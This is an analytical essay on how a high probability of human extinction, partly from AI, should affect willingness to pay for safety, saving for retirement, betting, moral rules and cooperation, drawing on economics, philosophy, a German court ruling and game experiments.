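Benefits that depend on survival lead to odd results when people use them to pay for safety. *Another Rationality Test* (Landsburg, 2011) gives a version of a puzzle about this by the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. In one case the gun holds two bullets, and you can pay to remove both. In the other it holds four, and you can pay to remove one. You have no heirs you care about, so money is worth nothing to you if you die.

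Almost everyone says they would pay more to remove both of the two bullets. That cuts the risk of death by 33 percentage points, while removing one of four cuts it by only 17. Landsburg had the same reaction, but argues that you should pay the same in both cases:

1. Removing both of two bullets from a six-chamber gun turns a one in three chance of death into no chance. Removing the only bullet from a three-chamber gun does exactly the same, so it is worth the same price.
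2. Suppose there is a 50% chance that your captors will execute you, and a 50% chance that you will play with the three-chamber gun. If they execute you, it makes no difference what you agreed to pay. The bullet is therefore still worth the same price.
3. A six-chamber gun with four bullets, one of them for sale, gives you the same gamble. Half the time, one of the three bullets you can't remove kills you. The other half of the time, you face three chambers and one removable bullet.

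The algebra confirms it. Let V be the utility of being alive with all your money and W the utility of being alive after paying, and count death as zero. At the highest price worth paying, paying and not paying are equally good:

two bullets: W = 4/6 × V

four bullets: 3/6 × W = 2/6 × V

Both lines give W = 2/3 × V, so the price is the same.

Most objections are to the second step. One of Landsburg's readers thought that removing the bullet should be worth half as much if there is an even chance of execution, because it would help only half the time. Landsburg replied that the money is worth half as much too, since you may not live to spend it. You would agree to pay the same price for a Rolls-Royce even if somebody might kill you before you could drive it. The execution is equally likely whether you pay or not, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and neither does an extinction that happens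 under both options.

The conclusion depends on money being useless to the dead. If a dollar mattered to you just as much after your death, perhaps because your children would inherit it, removing both bullets would be worth twice as much as removing one of four.

By the same method, removing one bullet from a six-chamber gun that holds m bullets is worth giving up a fraction 1 ÷ (7 − m) of the value of being alive. That is a sixth if the gun holds one bullet, a third if it holds four, and everything if it holds six. So you should give up more to go from four bullets to three than from one to none. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1979 that people feel the opposite. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, connect this with the certainty effect, people's tendency to give extra weight to a change that makes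 something certain or impossible.

The certainty effect isn't necessarily a mistake. A player who removes the only bullet can stop being afraid before anyone pulls the trigger, while a player who goes from four bullets to three is probably about as frightened as before. This relief is a benefit that comes before the end, and the algebra leaves it out. But a few minutes of calm seem unlikely to explain all of the difference for someone with decades of life at stake.

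### The dead-anyway effect

Pratt and Zeckhauser show that the same thing happens with small reductions in ordinary risks. Let p be a person's risk of death, and suppose that a treatment reduces it by a small amount r. Let A be the value to that person of an extra dollar if they live, and D its value if they die. The highest price worth paying is then roughly

price = r × (utility of living − utility of dying) ÷ (p × D + (1 − p) × A)

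The last bracket is how much the person can expect to lose by giving up a dollar. If money is worth less to the dead than to the living, the bracket shrinks as the risk of death rises, so the person would pay more for the same reduction in risk. This is called the dead-anyway effect, because someone who is likely to die anyway gives up little by spending money they will probably never use.

If money is worth nothing to the dead, the amount someone should pay for a given small reduction in their risk of death is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − p), where p is the risk they face. Someone who would pay $1,000 to reduce a 1% risk by one in ten thousand should pay about $2,000 for the same reduction if the risk is 50%, and about $10,000 if it is 90%. At 99% the formula gives about $100,000, but it is no longer reliable, because each further dollar is harder to spare after giving up that much money. Pratt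 and Zeckhauser call this the high-payment effect. It lowers the amount people will pay, and can outweigh the effect of a higher risk when one person has to pay for a large reduction.

Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, point out that this explanation assumes people can't buy insurance. With a fair annuity, someone without heirs gives up their savings if they die and receives more if they live. If 100 people each put in $1,000 and half of them die, the survivors get $2,000 each. No money goes unused at death, so the dead-anyway effect disappears. People without heirs should still pay more for safety when the risk is high, but now because a higher death rate means a larger payout for each survivor, and each dollar matters less to people who have more money.

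The result can reverse when people have heirs. Parents who live on a salary and have few savings may think a dollar would be worth more to their children after their death than it is to the family now. If they can't buy enough life insurance, a higher risk of death makes them less willing to spend money on safety. Breyer and Felder suggest that this could help explain why studies of what people will pay are so inconclusive. In a 1987 survey, people usually offered more for safety when the starting risk was lower.

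Neither correction applies well to extinction. An annuity works by moving money from those who die to those who survive, but extinction leaves no survivors. Heirs die too, so an inheritance helps them only if they can spend it first. The dead-anyway effect is therefore stronger for extinction than for most illnesses, as long as the money would have paid for something after the extinction.

Pratt and Zeckhauser also warn governments not to spend as a dying patient would. Money has lost most of its value to the patient, but a government spends the money of people who will mostly survive and still need it. Pratt and Zeckhauser would therefore remove this "dead-anyway effect" from the price the patient is willing to pay. If everyone faces the same risk of extinction, however, everyone's savings have lost value in the same proportion, and the correction makes no difference.

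### Paying with the future or with the present

The dead-anyway effect seems to conflict with the path argument, because it makes a given reduction in risk worth more as doom becomes more likely. Whether the two actually conflict depends on what people give up for that reduction.

Suppose that a project raises humanity's chance of survival by one in a million. As before, survival is worth 240 billion life-years, counting only people alive today. If the cost falls entirely on the survivors, they pay it only if there are any. With Δq as the increase in the chance of survival and S as the value of survival, the highest cost worth accepting is

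S × Δq ÷ (q + Δq)

If the sacrifice is relief people would have had before the ending, they lose it whether or not humanity survives. The largest loss worth accepting is then S × Δq, which doesn't depend on q.

| Chance of survival without the project | Highest cost to survivors (life-years) | Highest cost before the ending (life-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 480,000 | 240,000 |
| 10% | 2.4 million | 240,000 |
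| 1% | 24 million | 240,000 |
| 0.01% | 2.4 billion | 240,000 |

The pain clinics would prevent 18 million life-years of severe pain. With a 1% chance that humanity survives, the project would be worth that much pain if only the survivors suffered it, but not if people suffered it during the next ten years.

A high p(doom) is a good reason to sacrifice things that only survivors could use, but not relief that people would otherwise have now. If doom is unavoidable, anything set aside for survivors should go towards improving the path to it.

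Financing alone doesn't show whether a government is sacrificing present benefits or benefits that depend on survival. Suppose it pays for prevention by issuing bonds that fall due in thirty years. Only survivors would make the repayments, but the project needs engineers and materials today. If the engineers would otherwise have worked on a cathedral that takes fifty years to build, the country gives up a benefit that depends on survival. If the government takes nurses from the pain clinics, patients suffer at once, whenever the bonds fall due. Spending the reserve from the original example gives up little at high p(doom), but once the government has decided to spend it, money used for prevention can't go to the clinics.

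### Saving and planting with a high p(doom)

Some people have organised their finances around a high p(doom). Nate Soares told a podcast that he hasn't paid into his 401(k), an American retirement account he opened while working at Google, for a decade. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he puts the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50%. Soares also said that he doesn't think this is inevitable and does everything he can to prevent it. Not saving is consistent with that effort, because retirement savings benefit him only if he survives to use them, so on his estimate he gives up relatively little by not having them.

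Soares referred to a 1948 essay in which C. S. Lewis hoped that if the atomic bomb came, people would be doing ordinary things such as playing tennis. Soares would prefer them to be "lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties". Lewis's advice is better if nobody can stop the bomb, and Soares's is better if lobbying has a reasonable chance of helping.

*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* distinguishes hedging for survival from changing the odds of it. Bringing an umbrella on a hike hedges against rain, while rescheduling the hike changes the chance of getting rained on. The author and their spouse sold their shares in AI companies partly as a hedge for survival. They expected that if they were alive to enjoy the money in 2040, OpenAI's shares would probably be worthless.

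Suppose the shares are worth $100,000 today. If humanity survives, they have an 80% chance of becoming worthless and a 20% chance of tripling in value. So in the futures where anyone can spend the money, the shares are worth $60,000 on average, compared with $100,000 for cash (ignoring interest). The chance of survival multiplies both figures, so the couple should sell whether they put that chance at 90% or 1%. When both options pay off only after the danger has passed, it makes sense to plan as if humanity will survive.

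The chance of survival affects the choice when one option brings benefits now. The author admits to playing a lot of video games, and says that saving and investing make more sense the likelier the world is to last. The author has also planted two avocado trees, grown from pits in 2023. These choices are reasonably consistent, because growing a tree takes little effort. Even a modest chance of eating the fruit may justify it, and many people enjoy gardening anyway.

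Retirement saving is a bigger sacrifice. A simple model divides a person's lifetime income between their working years and a retirement of equal length. Assume that they will have no other income in retirement, and that doubling their spending always adds the same amount of utility. If q is the chance that they will live to need the savings, they should save a share of q ÷ (1 + q):

| Chance of needing the savings | Share of income to save |
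|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 1% | 1% |

The model is too crude for financial advice, but it shows why a pessimist might save less without stopping altogether. The first dollars saved are the most valuable, because they protect a surviving pensioner from having nothing. In November, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong readers, in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, whether they had stopped. One replied that people who see an 80% chance of dying within two years should still prepare for the remaining 20%. That is right, though a good plan for a 20% chance of survival may involve much less saving than a plan for certain survival.

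The chance in the table is also lower than the chance of survival, because people may survive and not need savings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, offers its employees no retirement plan. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, written by a former employee, says this seems to have begun with the thought that advanced AI would make everyone rich, and later came to reflect the expectation that it would kill everyone. The essay *no one in my org puts money in their pension* recalls an AI alignment researcher saying in 2022 that nobody at his workplace paid in more than the minimum. Optimism and pessimism about AI can both make a pension look pointless. Someone who gives a 60% chance to doom and a 30% chance to universal wealth should plan for a 10% chance of needing savings.

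However, AI could also leave people alive and poor. A reader who answered Annapurna mentioned the possibility of a permanent underclass, and another had become more careful with money because strange times seemed likely. Savings would be worth more than usual in such a future, so under the model it would make sense to save more.

Retirement accounts also offer some benefits before retirement. *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) argues that Americans who avoid them because they expect huge changes are often making a mistake, partly because the money is easier to withdraw than people assume. According to a comment on the pension essay, some accounts let savers withdraw their contributions without owing tax and, in an emergency, withdraw the rest and pay the tax later. The accounts also protect savings from many creditors in a bankruptcy. Money that a saver can withdraw next year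 isn't fully survival-dependent, so a high p(doom) is a weaker argument against these accounts than against a pension that stays locked until 65.

### Why bets on doom settle so little

Critics sometimes challenge people with a high p(doom) to bet on it. Nobody can collect on a bet after an extinction, so the pessimist has to receive the money first and repay it if humanity survives. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky, paying him $100 in advance. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030.

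Repaying double after 13 years is the same as borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Many people borrow at higher rates without expecting the world to end, so we can infer little about someone's p(doom) from their accepting the terms. A pessimist who wanted to spend more before the end could take out a long loan.

The lender also needs some assurance of being repaid. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* points out that pessimists who want to spend everything now have little reason to make sure they can repay. Yudkowsky can be a reliable borrower only if he keeps enough money aside, but then he can't enjoy that money before the end or, if he is right, afterwards. The post calls the bet mainly symbolic. The same problem makes fair annuities against extinction impossible, because money can't be moved from futures in which everyone dies to futures in which people live.

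People can still bet on events that would come before a catastrophe, such as whether an AI company will automate its research by a certain date. The winner could collect while money is useful. But such a bet tests only part of the forecast of catastrophe, since two people can agree on when a powerful system will arrive and disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

### Whether the path keeps its value without a future

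This report has so far counted benefits that arrive before the end at full weight. Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) gives reasons to doubt this. Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the continued life of other people after one's own death. In his doomsday case, you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. In his infertility case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, people can no longer have children and humanity is slowly dying out. Nobody's life is any shorter in the infertility case, so if it horrifies us, early death can't be the reason.

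Scheffler conjectures that people in these situations would lose interest in much of what they now do. The value of some of these activities plainly depends on people surviving. Cancer research may take generations to succeed, and there is less reason to strengthen a bridge against earthquakes if nobody will be around to cross it. His more surprising claim is about activities that people enjoy now. Writers and scholars may see their work as part of a tradition that others will continue, and could lose heart if nobody will. Scheffler suspects that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might seem less worthwhile, because we see such pleasures as part of a human life, and a human life as part of a continuing history. He doesn't think that people would lose interest in everything, since they would presumably still want to be free of severe pain.

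People can lose confidence in an activity that still has value. A depressed person may see no point in visiting friends and still be better off for going. But some of the loss would be real, because much of the value of a meal lies in enjoying it, which a dejected person may be unable to do. Scheffler's conjecture also has little direct evidence, since it rests on how readers imagine they would feel.

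The philosopher Susan Wolf, replying in the same book, doubts that the despair would last or be justified. People who all faced the same fate would have good reason to comfort and care for one another, and this could give some of their other activities a purpose again. For example, a concert might be worth giving for the sake of the audience. Wolf also discusses Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. If Alvy is wrong to give up over a distant ending, it isn't obvious why people should give up over a near one. A near ending is worse for long projects, but that hardly explains why something as brief as a meal should lose its value.

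Harry Frankfurt, another respondent, thinks that we value many things for their own sake, including friendship, music and the satisfaction of solving a hard problem, and that their value doesn't depend on anyone coming after us. Scheffler fairly replies that people may be able to value something for its own sake only under certain conditions. Someone in mourning, for example, may be unable to enjoy music they love for its own sake. But this shows only that such a loss is possible, and people who know they will die soon often go on enjoying music and friends.

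Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, examines Scheffler's further claim that in some respects the existence of future people matters more to us than our own survival. This claim needs more support than the two cases provide. Even if we could value little without a future for humanity, that future need not be what we value most. A pianist can't perform without a piano, but may care far more about the music. Someone who cites Scheffler to show that extinction outweighs everything before it would also need to show that humanity's future matters more than the things whose value to us depends on it.

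James Lenman's *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) takes nearly the opposite view. Humanity has to end at some point, and Lenman finds it hard to say why a later extinction would be better than an earlier one from an impersonal and timeless point of view, especially if it doesn't matter how many people ever live. He also denies that human history has a natural shape, like a story, that an early ending would spoil. In his view, our reasons to care about the timing come from our own place in history, including our concern for the generations close to us.

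If Lenman is right, much of the case against an early extinction concerns the harm to the last people, who would die young, lose their children or live without hope. Many ethicists reject his view because they think it is better for more people to have good lives. They could still accept his point about stories, which weakens the idea that a bad ending spoils the history before it. His argument also gives no reason to care less about pain before the ending.

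Scheffler's conjecture gives people another reason to protect a real chance of survival, because hope makes the present better. Suppose that confidence in humanity's future makes each life-year worth 10% more, and that the benefit is proportional to the confidence. If people knew that the chance of survival had risen by one percentage point, their added confidence would be worth 80 million life-years over the next ten years, in addition to the 2.4 billion from survival itself. If the catastrophe is unavoidable, no option can provide this benefit without deceiving people.

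If all of Scheffler's conjectures are right, cancer research, political reform for later generations and novels written for posterity would lose much or all of their value. Food, shelter, medical care, safety from violence and company would still be worth having, though people might enjoy some of them less. Relief from pain would lose the least value, since agony is bad for the person who feels it whatever happens to humanity later. Comforting people might become more valuable, because more of them would need it.

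Pain relief could still lose some value, because it also lets people get on with their lives. Suppose half of the clinics' benefit comes from ending the pain itself and half from what patients can then do. If the lack of a future halves the value of those activities, the clinics are worth 13.5 million life-years instead of 18 million. The health programme that gives 100,000 people ten more years each would lose a larger share of its value, because its only benefit is extra time to live. If a life-year also loses half its value, the programme's value falls from 1 million to 500,000, and the value of delaying the ending by a year falls from 8 billion to 4 billion. The more Scheffler is right, the stronger the case for relieving suffering in the remaining years rather than adding to them.

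## Whether right and wrong still bind when everyone will die anyway

Poisoning a hospice patient is murder, even if the patient had only a week to live. If humanity will die out in ten years, every victim of a wrong is in a similar position, and one might think that wrongs therefore matter less.

Some wrongs cause less harm when everyone will die soon anyway. A murder ten years before the end takes ten years from the victim instead of forty, and a thief who empties a 40-year-old's pension takes money the victim could never have used. Other wrongs, such as stealing this month's rent or torturing someone, do as much harm as ever. But many people think that killing someone is wrong for reasons beyond the years it takes from them, and those reasons might not weaken as the end approaches.

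### Passengers who would die anyway

In January 2005, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner as a last resort, if the hijackers meant to use the plane to kill people. Six people who often flew challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void. The court ruled this way partly because the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in such an operation, and partly because of the innocent people on board.

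One argument for the law was that the passengers were doomed anyway. Suppose 100 passengers will die in ten minutes, when hijackers fly their plane into a building and kill 500 people who would otherwise live another 40 years on average. Shooting the plane down takes about 17 hours of life from the passengers in total and saves 20,000 life-years on the ground. If only time alive matters, shooting it down is clearly the right choice.

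The court replied that the constitution protects each person's life and dignity equally, however long that person has left. If the state kills passengers on purpose to save others, it treats them as objects. The court called it a "preposterous fiction" that people consent to this by boarding a plane. It accepted that the state must also protect the people on the ground, but only by means the constitution allows.

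The judges also doubted that officials could know the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told them that fighter crews can see little of what happens on board, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain guesswork until the end. In 2003, an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a stolen light aircraft and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank, but he landed after the authorities let him make a telephone call.

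This doubt alone would not be enough to protect the passengers. If there were a 10% chance that the hijackers would land safely, shooting the plane down would take about 400 expected life-years from the passengers and save 18,000 on the ground. The ruling therefore depends mainly on the claim about dignity. The court had no such objection to shooting down a plane that carried only attackers, because they are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning away.

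A consequentialist can answer that the court interpreted one country's constitution and got the ethics wrong, since the 500 people on the ground have dignity too. The path argument doesn't settle this dispute. It requires the government to compare the paths, counting both the killing and the rescue, but doesn't specify how much weight each should have. It does rule out treating the killing as if it didn't matter because the victims will die soon.

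### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

People who help cause the catastrophe can make a similar excuse. An engineer at an AI company might say that the system will kill everyone whether or not she works on it. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) examined this excuse and several others that appeal to how little one person can change. Most people don't take it very seriously in actual cases, but Glover found it very hard to dispute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. Kagan (2011) likewise sees a problem for consequentialists when many people together do harm but no single person seems to make a difference.

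Sometimes the excuse is only that one person's share of the harm is too small to notice. In reply, Glover imagines a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred baked beans. If every bandit takes one bean from each bowl, no villager can tell what any particular bandit did, but everyone goes hungry. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch. This is a good reply to the excuse that one bean is nothing, but it doesn't address the excuse that somebody else would have taken the same beans.

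Derek Parfit tried to answer the second bandit. In his example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither man makes a difference. In 1984, Parfit held that each man still acts wrongly because together they kill him. He withdrew this claim in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), where he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that consequentialists never need to appeal to what people do together.

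On the revised view, when one gunman asks what he should do, the other's shot is a given, so his own makes the outcome no worse. Consequentialists can add that the two men together act wrongly, because together they could have let Parfit live. Parfit saw no more contradiction in this than in saying that people who are each weak can be strong together.

Parfit distinguished what is right given all the facts from what is right given the evidence, and the gunmen can still act wrongly in the second sense. Suppose ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and rescuers don't know which. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third gate, although one of the others would certainly save more. A gunman also has to act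 on the evidence, and can rarely be certain that the other shot will kill. If the other shot has a 5% chance of missing, and the victim would otherwise live another 40 years, firing shortens the victim's life by two years in expectation.

The engineer can apply the same test. Suppose AI will kill everyone in ten years and, if she refuses the job, someone equally good will start the same day. If she would give half her salary to the pain clinics and her replacement would not, a consequentialist should tell her to take the job.

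But the replacement has to be exactly as skilled as she is. If her extra skill brought the ending forward by a single minute, eight billion people would lose about 15,000 life-years between them. To make up for that, she would have to save about 1,500 people from dying now, so that each could live the last ten years. At $5,000 a life, that would cost more than $7 million. If a company badly wants to hire an engineer, it probably can't replace her without some delay.

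Refusing can also influence other people. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". One resignation may make the next one easier, and if enough engineers resign, the catastrophe may prove avoidable.

Lecture notes on Glover's paper in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) raise the worry that people would use this kind of reasoning to rationalise terrible behaviour. One solution the notes describe is to keep the idea secret from all but a few people. It is too late for that with AI, since people who build it already say their rivals would build it anyway.

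Non-consequentialists can reject the excuse that someone else would have done the same work, even when the replacement would have acted identically. Pomona College's notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) point out that Glover assumes only a difference to other people matters. Someone who cares about fairness thinks being unfair is bad even when it burdens no one. *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's earlier view and argues that in these cases people's intentions determine whether they act wrongly. On that account, an engineer who joins the company to help build the system may act wrongly, while one who joins to collect evidence for regulators may not, even if neither changes the outcome. Intentions also affect who is liable to punishment or owes compensation.

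The usual objection to non-consequentialist views is that they let people avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer as a result. If the engineer refuses the job and the clinics lose her donations, patients are worse off. That objection is serious if she would really donate. But if she wouldn't and simply wants the job, a consequentialist who is sure that someone else would do exactly the same work can say only that it makes no difference whether she takes it. A non-consequentialist can say that she shouldn't take it, because she would be helping to kill everyone.

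### Desperate measures

The engineer's excuse is that nothing she does matters. Other people might conclude that when everyone's life is at stake, anything is allowed. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post argues against this at length.

Yudkowsky argues that breaking one's ethics achieves nothing if the world is lost anyway, so even people who would do something terrible to save the world have no reason to do it. He also rejects lying about the danger to keep the public calm or attract money. If good people lie, others can't learn anything from what they say, and good people can no longer work together. If a real chance of rescue appeared, the people they had deceived would have no reason to believe them.

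Yudkowsky also thinks that extreme schemes don't work in practice. To show how people misjudge them, he gives the example of robbing a bank to help the poor. Some people immediately think of the chance of arrest, the cost of insurance and the damage to trust in society. Others see only the grateful poor, and he advises them to rely on ordinary moral feeling instead of calculating. He says that he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world, and that no such act exists. His prohibition is therefore not absolute, because it depends partly on the claim that such acts would fail.

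Let H be the harm an extreme act does on the path. Someone who counts only consequences has a reason to do it when

Δq × S > H

If doom is unavoidable, no harm is worth doing for the sake of survival, because the survival effect Δq is zero. But Δq can be above zero if doom is only very likely, so in principle there can again be a reason for extreme acts.

Even when doom is certain, people may be tempted by extreme acts that might postpone it. One commenter on the post thought that drastically worsening people's lives to slow technology down might be worth considering if it saved the whole future, but obviously not if it gained only three more years. This is less obvious if only life-years count. If ten years remained, three more would be worth having unless the measures made all thirteen years more than 23% worse.

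Another commenter objected that the post assumes no unethical plan will work. The commenter would accept breaking moral rules to improve the odds of success by about one in 100,000. If the probability of survival rises by the same amount, the expected gain is 2.4 million life-years, counting only people alive today. That is more than twice the gain from giving 100,000 people with a fatal disease ten more years of life, so the commenter was asking for a substantial benefit in return for the harm.

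The best reply in the discussion was that most people can't judge such small effects and often get even the direction wrong. Suppose a plan would do a million life-years' worth of harm to innocent people, and would raise the chance of survival by one in 100,000 if the planner is right but lower it by the same amount if not. The planner would need to be more than 71% sure of being right for the expected benefit to outweigh the harm, and few people with a desperate plan have evidence that good.

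Yudkowsky asked whether the idea was to do the bad thing and then almost certainly have everyone die anyway. That is a weak objection to an expected-value argument, since a plan can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. His stronger reply was that an unethical plan would damage the reputations of people who are gathering resources and looking for a real opportunity, so it could easily reduce the chance of survival.

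One participant suspected that some people who dislike breaking popular moral rules, whatever ethical theory they profess, sometimes talk about side effects to hide that dislike. People can easily stop looking for consequences once they reach the conclusion they wanted. The warning is fair, but it applies at least as much to someone who wants a plan to succeed.

These practical arguments also weaken as S, the value of survival, grows. If survival is worth 10^16 life-years, a 1 in 100,000 chance of it is worth 100 billion life-years, and the harm to innocent people hardly affects the result. Being 51% sure that the plan helps would be enough to justify it. The only firm objection then is a moral limit, such as the rule that nobody may kill innocent people as a means of saving others.

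The German court applied such a limit to the passengers, but left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives to stop an attack aimed at destroying society. Some philosophers think that even the rule against killing can be broken when enough lives are at stake, and extinction is the obvious case. But a plan with one chance in 100,000 of preventing extinction is very different from one that would prevent it, because its victims would certainly suffer and it would almost certainly fail. It would also be strange to let one person's guess about a tiny probability override other people's rights, when the court thought a minister couldn't reliably judge what was happening on a single plane.

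Honesty raises a harder problem if doom is certain. Lies can no longer prevent a rescue, and they might preserve the confidence in humanity's future that, if Scheffler is right, makes ordinary life more worthwhile. But people who don't know about the ending will save for pensions they can't receive and put off things they would rather do now. A doctor who hides a fatal diagnosis takes away the same choices from a patient. The clinics also need patients to trust what the government tells them, and such a secret would be very hard to keep for ten years.

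### How people behave near a known end

Nobody has observed people facing certain extinction, so the evidence comes from less serious endings, such as the end of a game. Economists have had people play the Prisoner's Dilemma several times against the same opponent. In each round, a player chooses whether to cooperate or to defect for a bigger payoff at the other's expense. A player who defects early risks retaliation, but nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a selfish player defects in it. If both players expect that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so in theory selfish players who know when the game ends never cooperate.

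Real players do cooperate in games they know will end. *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986) reports an experiment in which 35 German students each played 25 games of ten rounds, changing opponents after every game. Two cooperators earned 60 pfennigs each per round, and two defectors earned 10. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 145, while the cooperator lost 50. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end, and once one of them defected, neither cooperated again.

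They also learned to defect sooner. The average round in which players intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. These averages are partly estimates, because when an opponent defected first, Selten and Stoecker had to infer the player's intention from written reasons, stated expectations and earlier behaviour.

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 340 people and reported a new one. In the new experiment, American students played up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 51 points and mutual defection 39 in both versions of the game. In the "easy" version, a player who defected against a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the "difficult" version, the defector got 87 and the cooperator got 5. The table shows how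 often players cooperated.

| Game | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29.1% | 19.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49.3% | 57.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49.0% | 45.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 79.7% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |

Hardly anyone cooperated in the last round, but in the easy eight-round game, experience made people more cooperative at the start. When Embrey and colleagues used the players' habits to simulate a thousand games of this kind, first-round cooperation stayed above 80%. They also designed the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game so that cooperating at the start was equally attractive in both, and first-round cooperation was about the same in the two. So people seem to respond more to what they can still gain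 from cooperating than to the number of rounds left.

These games are weak evidence about a catastrophe. The students could spend their winnings afterward, whereas nobody could spend stolen money after an extinction, so cheating at the last moment would lack its main reward. The students also learned to defect near the end by playing many games, and humanity would face extinction only once. In Selten and Stoecker's first five games, fewer than a fifth of pairs followed the pattern that almost all followed in the last five. The date of a real catastrophe might also be uncertain. Embrey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people cooperated much more in the first round when chance decided the game's length than when they knew it in advance, though the expected length was the same.

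A much larger study, *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017), analysed 275 million records of 81,174 people who tested the Korean online game ArcheAge over eleven weeks. Players knew that the company would delete every character and possession when the test ended, so penalties for bad behaviour would soon mean nothing.

There was no general breakdown. The game treats killing a character of one's own race as murder. Murders were common at first, became rarer relative to permitted kills, and increased again in roughly the last third of the test. Only 334 players committed murder in the final two weeks. Some of them had been violent throughout, while others killed much more as the end approached. In public group channels, the mood stayed level or became slightly happier. Players who stayed to the end were especially likely to send more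 messages, exchange more items and form more groups than usual on their last day.

The players also did less to improve their characters, completing fewer quests and gaining fewer levels. The study's title reverses a saying, often credited to Martin Luther, about planting an apple tree even if the world were to end tomorrow. But doing fewer quests was hardly a moral failure, because most of the reward would have come after the deletion.

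Players who quit before the end behaved worse than those who stayed. Killing other players ranked sixth among the actions most likely to increase on a quitter's last day, compared with 48th for those who stayed. Both groups could escape the penalties, so impunity alone doesn't explain the difference. A shared ending may bring people together, but Kang and colleagues suggest that quitters had also lost their attachment to the game, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

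Nobody died when the company wiped the servers, and the players kept their jobs, their families and each other. Killing a character is a far smaller wrong than killing a person. People in a real catastrophe would be frightened and grieving, which might make them kinder or much more dangerous. This was also the fourth of five closed tests of the game, so many players probably expected its world to return.
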